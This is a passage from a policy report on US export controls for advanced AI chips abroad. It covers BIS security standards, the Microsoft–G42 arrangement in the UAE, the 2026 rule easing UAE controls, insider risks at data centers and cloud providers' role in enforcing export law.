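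### How many inspectors BIS has

BIS reserved the right to audit the records and the buildings, but it may have lacked the resources to do so. Its enforcement budget of $57 million covers all controlled goods, not only chips. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's territory included four of the five countries that BIS now considers most prone to diversion, though BIS may have hired more officers since the report.

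Inspecting American operators alone is more feasible than this suggests. US companies operated about 140 of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues counted, some of them still only planned. If one inspector needs a week at each site, visiting all 140 takes 140 weeks. Three or four full-time inspectors could do that every year, with a travel budget and some technical training. The estimate is rough, because some sites are many times larger than others and a good inspector would check the logs as well as the servers. But the cost would be small compared with that of the chips. BIS would find it much harder to also inspect every foreign buyer, reseller and warehouse, which is a fair argument for concentrating chips with a few large operators.

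Publicity could help a little. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) said the regulations would list the name and location of each data center approved under the original program. Journalists and former employees would at least have known which buildings were supposed to be secure.

If BIS found a violation, it could revoke the operator's status in one country or worldwide, deny it further chips or seek other penalties. BIS does sometimes remove companies from its approved lists. At the end of 2025, it took three facilities in China off the older VEU program, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Losing the status everywhere would be a very heavy penalty for a large cloud company, so BIS would probably hesitate to impose it for a broken camera or a late report. The power to revoke the status in a single country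 is more useful because officials might use it.

### How strong an attacker the standard could stop

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels according to the kind of attacker that an AI developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
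| SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, a few months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

BIS did not assign Supplement No. 10 to one of these levels, but SL3 seems about right. An operator who followed the supplement properly would have good ordinary security, a program against insiders and few ways to reach the weights, the sort of measures RAND recommends at that level. The rate limits are closer to RAND's advice for defending against stronger attackers. But at the higher levels RAND wants hardware to enforce such limits, whereas BIS would have accepted software limits, which an intruder with administrator rights might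 switch off.

BIS worries most about theft by China, which can mount operations at SL4 and SL5. Even perfect compliance would therefore leave a gap between the standard and the threat, at least for weights. The gap is smaller for chips, because they can't be stolen over the internet. It isn't clear that BIS could have required much more in 2025. Nevo and colleagues thought that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and a standard that no company could meet would have stopped exports.

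Newer federal proposals place no obligations on American cloud companies at commercial sites abroad, such as those in Singapore. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers for military and intelligence use. In August NIST proposed adding controls for AI systems, including protection of model weights, to its 800-53 catalog.

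### Paperwork and liability

Critics of certification argue that it measures paperwork. An operator can have a flawless incident plan that nobody on the night shift has read, and an assessor who visits for perhaps two weeks will see everyone on their best behavior. Companies also learn what assessors look for, and may spend money documenting 400 controls that they could have spent finding the one forgotten key. On this view, an audited site could even be worse than an unaudited one, because officials stop worrying about it.

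Much of this is true, and the Microsoft breach supports it. The supplement was least specific about tampering and seizure, where good paperwork is easiest to produce and is the weakest evidence of security.

For American operators in the five countries, the alternative to certification is the November exclusion and its reporting requirement, not the competent security with which critics tend to compare it. American courts may have power over an operator, but they can act only if someone has broken a rule. An American operator in Thailand that left its server room unlocked might be in breach of its customers' contracts, but it is hard to see which condition of the exclusion it would have broken. It would have broken several conditions of Supplement No. 10. If its managers had reported that the operator met those conditions, BIS would have had their signed false statement, which is much easier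 to prosecute than carelessness.

A baseline security standard also matters because most thieves are not states. A landlord's employee, or a reseller looking for a site with poor records, will generally target the least guarded one. Windowless walls and a count of the chips on arrival are adequate against such people, and they cost little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a site.

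If BIS writes a new standard, the chip count is the part most worth fixing. BIS could have the outside assessor count the chips in a random list of servers, on a day BIS picks. It could also choose the assessor itself and charge the operator, so the assessor would not depend on the operator for next year's contract.

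## Microsoft's data centers in the United Arab Emirates

Microsoft runs advanced American chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in buildings that a local company developed for it. Microsoft has published some of its chip numbers, and outside researchers have toured a site, so more is known about this arrangement than about most data centers abroad.

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Emirati AI company whose license negotiations had frustrated Biden officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to Microsoft (2024), G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so he would have a say in any decision to seize Microsoft's servers.

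### The landlord

Khazna, a data center developer, supplies the buildings. As of 2021, G42 held 60 percent of Khazna and the state-owned telecoms company e& held 40 percent, though those shares may have changed since. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three sites that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft in late 2024. Two were to draw 30 megawatts each, and the third, in the emirate of Ajman, was to draw 100 megawatts. CSIS estimated that the three sites could hold 80,000 to 90,000 H100s in total.

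Microsoft keeps the chips in rented buildings, and it owns part of G42, the landlord's parent company. Smith's seat on G42's board lets Microsoft see more of the company's affairs than an ordinary tenant could. But Microsoft also has a financial interest in G42's success, and it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its investment in G42. Reporting a violation by G42 could therefore be very expensive for Microsoft too.

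In February 2024, e&, Khazna's other owner, signed a memorandum with Huawei on making its networks and data centers more energy-efficient. CSIS could not tell from the public statements whether that work might involve data centers that American companies run.

### Huawei's equipment and the investments in China

G42 had to distance itself from China before it could expect many American chips. It told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and watched the removal. Their account is more credible than G42's, but Microsoft needed the deal to go through.

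What happened to the investments is less clear. G42 said it had sold its holdings in ByteDance and other Chinese companies in November 2023. Bloomberg later reported that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. CSIS thought this looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. Removing the hardware probably matters more for a data center's security, because a Huawei switch can carry traffic out of the building. But the shareholdings are still evidence about where Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, thinks his interests lie.

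American intelligence agencies had a more serious worry. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the agencies had accused G42, in a 2022 assessment, of passing technology to Huawei that China then used to improve two of its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The evidence behind the assessment is not public, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

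Two Republican House committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, wanted the intelligence agencies to study G42's ties to China before its partnership with Microsoft went further. Their July 2024 letter (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024) describes a deal in two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict what sensitive technology G42 received. The second would involve exporting such technology to the UAE, and the chairmen said it would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails".

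### The assurance agreement

Microsoft's answer to such concerns was the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which they drew up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft (2025) says that it binds them to meet or exceed US standards on:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
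- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on the identity of customers

According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 is not allowed to use Microsoft's services or the chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors that also work for the US Defense Department reportedly test the sites for weaknesses.

Microsoft's two public statements describe the agreement but do not quote its wording, specify the penalties for breaking it, or name anyone outside the two companies who could enforce it. If G42 misused a chip, Microsoft could presumably sue or withdraw its services. According to Microsoft's description, the US government is not a party to the agreement, so it would have to use its powers over exports. The two companies could also amend the agreement if both consented.

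Part of the arrangement is designed to keep the US government from reading customers' data. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, has software that runs on Azure and encrypts that data. G42 told the CSIS researchers that foreign governments could obtain the encrypted data but could not read it. One of its examples was the CLOUD Act, the American law that lets investigators demand data an American company stores abroad. If a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's files, Microsoft could therefore comply in full without investigators being able to read them. Investigators could still ask for the customer's name, bills and records of how much computing it had used, which may be enough to catch a front company, but they would learn much less about what the customer had done with the chips.

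### What the CSIS researchers saw

In October 2024 a group of American policy scholars, including the four who wrote the CSIS report, toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE's embassy helped arrange meetings, and its government paid travel costs for some of the group, but not for those from RAND. CSIS itself paid for the research and writing, and says the UAE had no input into the text.

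G42 and Microsoft representatives told the visiting researchers that the security controls matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found this plausible and saw nothing that contradicted it, but wrote that they were "not in a position to fully verify" G42's broader claims. A tour provides limited evidence because visitors can see the guards and ask to read the security policy, but can't tell whether the operator follows it.

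G42's documents listed more than 100 controls that it had voluntarily adopted from the NIST 800-53 catalog. Three months after the visit, BIS adopted the FedRAMP High selection, which has about 400 controls, as its standard. Comparing the counts is crude, because some controls matter far more than others and Microsoft applies its own controls to Azure, but it suggests that G42 would have needed to do more to meet that standard.

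Companies design commercial standards mainly to protect against crime and breaches of privacy. The CSIS report expresses doubt that even full compliance with them would hold off a determined state, in the UAE or in the United States.

A G42 executive said the company's costs were "too high at the moment due to compliance" and that it was losing customers to competitors with looser rules. The executive wanted Washington to impose the same requirements on companies everywhere. That request is reasonable, but the complaint also shows that G42 had a commercial reason to drop some of its controls if Washington stopped asking for them.

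### From American operators to local ones

Microsoft obtained licenses to ship AI chips to the UAE under both Biden and Trump. It reports the totals as equivalents of the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, rather than as numbers of chips. The Biden-era licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, to be supplied as Nvidia's newer GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 on 16-bit numbers, so the second approval covered roughly 7,500 chips.

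For a few weeks that autumn, the US government seemed to have settled on American custody of the chips as its policy for the UAE. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October the government cleared chip exports for American companies such as Oracle while G42 was still waiting. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive predicted that other American companies, and possibly G42, would get licenses next.

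G42 got its approval on November 19, 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) also gives the figure as 35,000 per company.

The amounts are easier to compare in H100s. The conversions below use 16-bit speed and are approximate.

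| Approved | Recipient | Published figure | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |

The chips covered by the Biden-era licenses would have filled less than half of one of Microsoft's 30-megawatt sites. G42's single approval was for more than three times the computing power of all the licenses Microsoft had reported combined. If American custody had been the main reason to let chips into the UAE, one would expect Microsoft to have been licensed for more computing power than G42.

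The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the November approvals but did not publish them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still unsettled at the time. In February 2026, G42 announced a system for monitoring the American chips in its own data centers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026). A local operator was thus offering the US government some of the assurances that American custody is meant to provide.

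By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of country groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5, which contains close American allies. It published the rule four days later. BIS had not been enforcing its chip license requirement in A:5 countries, so the move would normally have let every buyer in the UAE without a Chinese parent company buy chips without a license.

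BIS did not go that far. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless everyone who will receive and use them is on an approved list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027
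- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications that involve MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, but it did not exempt MGX.

Just Security wrote that the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. That is roughly right for the government and for G42 until April, though BIS's separate restrictions on forbidden users and uses still apply to them. It would be wrong for the country as a whole, since an Emirati company that isn't on the list still needs a license. Just Security also says G42 can now build enormous data centers "at home and abroad", but the exemption covers only chips going to or within the UAE.

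The least discussed entry on the list, and probably the most generous, now allows the UAE's armed forces to receive any number of advanced chips without a license or an American operator. This permission has no expiry date.

### What happened to the conditions

BIS attaches its conditions to licenses, so an exporter that no longer needs a license no longer has to accept those conditions. This also affects chips already in the country, because Section 750.7 of the export regulations releases companies from the conditions of an earlier license once the same goods can be exported to them without one. Microsoft and G42 had each agreed to security conditions to get their chips, and the July rule appears to have freed both companies from them without anyone deciding they were unnecessary.

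Just Security makes this argument about remote access specifically. The licenses had limited Chinese customers' use of data centers in the UAE, and those limits ended with the licenses. BIS partly filled the gap in November with its rule on renting computing power to companies with Chinese parents, which appears to apply in the UAE too. The rule is blunter than a license because it applies only above a fixed amount of computing power, while BIS could have used a license condition to bar such customers from a particular site altogether.

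BIS could have kept the conditions by writing them into the exemption. It listed the approved companies in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of its regulations (not the Supplement No. 8 that told VEU applicants what to submit). The tables give each company's name and the scope of its approval, but nothing about guards, audits or customers. An added column could have made G42's approval depend on passing an annual inspection.

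G42's approval expires in April 2027, and this deadline may work as a substitute for conditions. BIS said it would look at each applicant's compliance record, so G42 has good reason to comply until then. The expiry won't affect chips that have already arrived, because the rule doesn't require G42 to return them. The armed forces and the eight American companies face no expiry date.

Microsoft's sites are probably almost as secure as they were in June 2026. The company still has its contract with G42, its federal customers and a reputation to protect, and it is still subject to American courts. But it no longer has an obligation to BIS to keep the sites secure, so if it cuts spending on guards in Ajman in 2028, export officials may have no grounds to object.

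### Arguments over the change

The administration defended the rule mainly as a reward for an ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in the war with Iran and its commitment to prevent the misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. BIS added in the rule that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with local authorities.

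Emirati officials and Microsoft executives made some of the better arguments for the change. The officials told the CSIS researchers that they could not plan around American rules that kept changing, and one objected to sharing group D:4 with "our crazy neighbors". The executives argued that Chinese companies would have supplied the UAE if Microsoft had not. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* records that the two governments had agreed in May 2025 on a cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. That is about 30 times the power of Microsoft's three planned sites, and BIS would have struggled to license the chips for it one shipment at a time.

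Critics reply that the United States got very little in return. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, and it warned that American officials would now have less authority to protect model weights in the Gulf. It also objected to putting so much computing power within range of Iranian missiles.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. If true, this is a strong reason to distrust how the administration reached its decision, but whether the chips are safe depends on what G42 and Microsoft do with them.

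The administration's case is strongest on speed and on the UAE's value as an ally. Neither required BIS to give up its security conditions.

### Making G42 American

BIS says that G42 and Core42 must apply again if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. It hasn't defined the phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS's explanation implies that a company that becomes American will keep its approval. But a stricter note to the list ends both approvals on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

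Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. By September 2026, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which cites Bloomberg.

A sale of G42 to Microsoft or another large cloud company could put the chips in the custody of an American operator, if the buyer took over the control software and chose the customers. A sale to a group of passive American funds would leave the same managers running the same servers, possibly with the UAE's national security adviser still as chairman. BIS could call G42 a US company after either sale.

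## Local staff and insider risk

Whoever ends up owning G42, people in the UAE will guard its data centers, run the cooling and replace broken servers. Local staff will do the same work at Microsoft's sites there and at any other American data center abroad. An insider is someone who already has permission to enter the building or use its systems, so they don't need to break in.

### Who can reach the machines

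The four dangers of operator custody are chip theft, use by barred customers, theft of model weights, and seizure. Most data center jobs give workers a chance to cause at least one of these.

| Job | What the person can usually reach | Losses the person could cause or assist |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities engineer | Power and cooling, sometimes the server room | Stolen chips, seizure |
| Guard | Doors, cameras, visitor records | Stolen chips, seizure |
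| Hardware technician | Open servers, drives, spare parts | Stolen chips, stolen weights if the drives are unencrypted, seizure |
| Network engineer | Switches and the traffic through them | Stolen weights, barred use, seizure |
| Remote administrator | Control software, accounts, often the logs | Barred use, stolen weights |
| Contractor | Whatever the job requires, for a short time | Depends on the job, most often stolen chips |
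| Landlord's employee | Building keys, power, cameras | Stolen chips, seizure |

Someone will probably notice a stolen server eventually, because it leaves a gap in the rack. But an administrator can copy model weights or open an account for a barred customer without moving any hardware, and may also control the logs that would record these actions.

Local staff also affect how much a government would gain by seizing a data center. The government would need people who can run it, and the technicians already working there are the obvious candidates.

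An operator has less power over some local staff in a building it rents. Microsoft can ask its landlord, Khazna, to remove a guard, but it can't dismiss the guard directly.

### Vetting for ties to China

Supplement No. 10, the security standard that BIS has since withdrawn, included rules about staff. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, the operator had to:

- write a plan for vetting everyone with access to the building or its systems
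- check anyone who could enter without an escort against US sanctions lists
- exclude from such access anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List or a sanctions list
- look more closely at anyone who had worked for other companies headquartered in those places, in case they still had ties or obligations there
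- run a program to detect and manage insider threats, following a guide from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA

BIS also named a NIST control that extends an operator's staff rules to outside firms, so the landlord's guards would not have escaped them.

The specific checks applied to people with unescorted access to the data center, which a remote administrator may never visit. On a literal reading, only the general plan covered such administrators, and BIS did not say what the plan had to contain.

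A larger gap is that the employment checks did not look for ties to the host government. BIS designed them to find ties to China and similar states. They would have excluded a technician who had once repaired phone masts for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, but not a former officer of the UAE's intelligence services applying for a job in Abu Dhabi. Such a hire is plausible. CSIS cites reports that G42, the parent company of Microsoft's landlord, absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that *Wired* linked to covert hacking of journalists and activists for the Emirati government.

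BIS had a practical reason for leaving the host government out. Singapore and the UAE both conscript young men, so a ban on former members of the host country's armed forces would have excluded most male citizens. It would also have insulted governments whose cooperation BIS wanted. The insider-threat program was broad enough that a careful operator could have used it to cover the host government. BIS could have required more without banning anyone, for example by making administrators disclose past intelligence work or close relatives in the security services.

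### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

The best-documented case of a friendly government recruiting insiders at an American technology company occurred at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, worked at its San Francisco headquarters from 2013 to 2015 and managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to Collins (2026), his job gave him access to a tool for retrieving users' private identifying data. The Center Square reports that he passed information about Saudi dissidents to a senior Saudi official and received $300,000.

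FBI agents questioned Abouammo in 2018, more than three years after he had left the company. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case*, 2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned one of his convictions, for obstructing the investigation, because prosecutors had tried him on that charge in the wrong state (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The ruling did not change the finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

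Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who helped keep Twitter's systems running. They said he looked up more than 6,000 accounts over about six months in 2015. Twitter put him on leave that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, out of reach of American courts.

Saudi Arabia is now a destination for large numbers of American chips, but it is not a D:5 country, so BIS's employment checks would not have screened for ties to it. However, both men worked in California, and the Saudi government wanted the names of its critics, which are much easier to pass on than a server or a terabyte of weights. The case shows that such a government will recruit insiders, but not that it would do so to get computing power. If it did, recruiting would presumably be easier at home, where it can approach employees and their families without sending anyone abroad.

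### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently and was authorized to see confidential information about Google's data centers and the models they ran. Google described him as a junior employee, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

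Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and had taken more than 500 by the following May. The files described the design of Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine. During that time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese startup and then founded another.

Google had guards, cameras, restricted floors, logs of file transfers and a system that compared employees' badge records with the locations of their logins. It still took more than 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. In early December 2023 Google caught a new batch within six days, but Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Google did not discover his earlier copying. On about December 29 it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a company. Its investigators then searched his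 network history and found the earlier uploads. They also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Wire China (2026) notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day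 less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The Chinese business ties that prosecutors described began about three years after Google hired Ding in 2019, so a check of his employment history at hiring would not have found them. The case also suggests that staff in the United States are not necessarily safer than staff abroad. Ding copied the documents in California, and a technician in Malaysia would normally have no access to them.

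The Ding case is weaker evidence about theft of chips or weights, because Ding took neither. It also doesn't show that guards and logs are useless, since Google had logged the uploads all along and used the logs within days once someone had a reason to look.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

The people who administer an American company's machines may be in a third country. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and department rules allowed access only to American citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

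Microsoft responded to those rules with "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe a repair and send the necessary commands, and the escort would enter them into the government's system, so the engineer never had direct access. But one contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would "have no idea" if a file with a harmless name did something malicious.

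Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the arrangement, defended it by citing training and audit logs as additional safeguards, and called the remaining risk minimal. One escort told ProPublica that somebody would certainly catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before damage was done.

That delay matters more when someone copies a model's weights than when a barred customer rents chips. An operator that discovers the rental after a week can close the account, leaving the customer with only a week's computing, but it can't get copied weights back.

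Nobody has shown publicly that the engineers in China did any harm. ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using the engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation. According to ProPublica, he considered the program compliant with contracting rules but an unacceptable risk to the department. Microsoft also confirmed a similar arrangement in a cloud service for civilian agencies, which ProPublica reported was used by parts of the Commerce Department. In December 2025 President Trump signed a law that bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the Pentagon's cloud.

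The law covers the Pentagon's systems, not a commercial data center in Johor or Abu Dhabi. BIS's withdrawn standard might not have prevented the practice either. Microsoft began using escorts at about the time it won federal approval to handle data at FedRAMP's high level, on which BIS later based its standard. The checks on unescorted visitors would not have applied to the engineers, because they worked for an American company and did not enter the data centers.

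There is no public evidence that Microsoft runs its chips in the UAE this way. But the case shows that an official can know that a company is American and has passed an audit, and still not know which country its administrators work in. BIS could require operators to report where their administrators work.

### Controls and their costs

An operator can't be sure that everyone it employs is honest, so it also has to limit what a dishonest employee can do alone.

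The oldest method is escorting, in which an employee accompanies and watches a visitor, such as an electrician, in the server room. NIST's maintenance guidance says escorts should be technically qualified, which those in Microsoft's arrangement often were not. Keeping one escort on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. That costs about $158,000 at $18 an hour, or $876,000 at $100 an hour, a plausible rate for an engineer who understands the work. Even the higher figure is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips at a typical site. But good engineers may not want to work overnight as escorts.

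A two-person rule requires two authorized people for a sensitive task, such as opening a rack or exporting a large file. If one technician in 100 would agree to help a thief and the operator pairs technicians at random, the chance that both would agree is about one in 10,000. That estimate doesn't hold when a government applies the pressure, because it can pressure both people. The rule is stronger if the second person watches by camera from another country. The rule roughly doubles the labor for each task it covers, and people on a short-staffed night shift will be tempted to skip it.

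Operators can also separate physical access from administrative access. An administrator elsewhere shuts down a faulty server but can't enter the building. A technician on site then replaces it, without having a password or knowing whose work ran on it. This makes it much harder for either of them alone to steal a working server or its data unnoticed. Repairs take longer, but the cost is modest. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a two-hour delay on an eight-chip server costs $40, unless the fault has stopped a job running across thousands of other chips.

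Remote administration from the United States would make it harder for the host government to reach the people with passwords. An operator would have to pay American salaries, cover nights and weekends, and rely on a network link that the host government may control. Microsoft cited cost to federal officials as its reason for not hiring Americans to maintain the government cloud directly, according to Indy Crowley, the manager who promoted the escort system. The operator would also still need someone on site to replace parts, and staff in the United States can be dishonest too, as Google found.

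Encryption protects weights on a stolen drive or a tapped cable if the thief can't get the keys. It adds relatively little delay or expense. But a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an administrator with enough control over that machine may be able to read them at that point. Encryption also doesn't stop someone from stealing the chips themselves.

Operators track hardware with inventories and asset tags. Each server gets a number and often an electronic tag that sensors at the doors can read. Tags are cheap, but a tag shows only its own location, which may not be the server's. Operators also have to allow for legitimate removals. If 5 percent of the chips at a site with 16,000 fail each year, about 15 leave the building every week for repair or disposal. Someone other than the technician should match each removed chip to a record of its fault. Signed reports from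 the chips could help with this.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an operator applies such controls every day. The UAE site that the CSIS researchers toured had measures against insider threats, but a tour could not show how well they worked.

### Local hires and expatriates

An American operator has some reasons to staff its foreign sites with Americans. The US government can check an American's history more easily than a foreigner's and can prosecute an American who returns home. An expatriate is also less likely to have parents or children in the host country whom officials could threaten.

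Host governments often want operators to hire their citizens. The UAE told private companies with 50 or more employees to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs to 10 percent by the end of 2026, although many free-zone companies are exempt. An operator could meet a quota of that size by hiring Emirati accountants, sales staff and building engineers, and keep its administrators elsewhere. A quota for technical jobs, or a rule that certain systems need local administrators, would be a much bigger problem.

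In the UAE, visas probably matter more than hiring quotas. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with more than half in Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Some of the other 85 percent will be Emiratis who studied abroad, but the country depends heavily on foreign workers. The government can threaten to cancel a foreign technician's visa without accusing anyone of a crime. That may be enough to pressure someone with a mortgage and children in a local school. An American passport helps a little because the embassy will ask questions, but it doesn't give the technician a right to stay.

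Expatriate staff have one advantage over local citizens: they can leave the country more easily. An operator could build on this by promising a job in another country to any employee who reports pressure from officials. The promise would cost almost nothing unless someone used it, and it would give a frightened employee a reason to speak up. A local citizen with elderly parents in the same city would find the offer much harder to accept.

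Abouammo's case shows that using American staff does not eliminate the risk. He was an American citizen working at an American headquarters when a foreign official recruited him. Vetting can find debts, false credentials and undisclosed employers, but it can't predict who will accept $300,000 two years later.

The same engineer may be a greater risk in Shenzhen than in Seattle, because pressure from China's security services depends largely on where people and their families live. Jeremy Daum, a researcher on Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company could hardly resist a direct request from those services. Erickson, the former Microsoft engineer, seems to understate this risk. Unlike the advocates of American-only staffing, he saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees based in other countries.

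According to Just Security, the conflict with Iran is likely to make skilled workers harder to attract and retain in the Gulf, especially in the UAE. An operator that can't fill its night shift may keep the locks and cameras but let technicians work alone instead of in pairs.

The operator could sensibly leave most of the power, cooling, guarding and repair work to local staff, provided it escorts them in the server room and keeps passwords and encryption keys outside the host country. A dishonest local technician could still steal a few chips, but a good inventory would reveal the theft. A dishonest administrator in Seattle could do more damage, so the operator should watch its American administrators at least as closely as its technicians in Abu Dhabi.

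## Cloud providers as enforcers of export controls

A barred customer that applies under a plausible company name and pays its bills on time may get access to the chips without help from a dishonest administrator. Operator custody relies on the cloud company to identify and refuse such customers, so a private business has to enforce export law against its own paying customers.

Until November 2026 there was little law for it to apply.

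### Why renting was not exporting

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether export controls covered computing power that customers used over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception was for a provider that knew its service would directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons.

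BIS later applied the same reasoning to software. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) explains that a foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back, but never receives the program.

Both answers were reasonable readings of rules about shipments. They work poorly for AI, because a developer who trains a model on rented chips keeps the model and no longer needs the chips.

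### What section 744.24 changed

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, reads the November rule as narrowing BIS's old position rather than fully reversing it. Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since November 19, 2026, regulates the chips instead of the rental. Exporters need a license for chips they know will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews the applications case by case. An operator abroad also needs a license if it takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.

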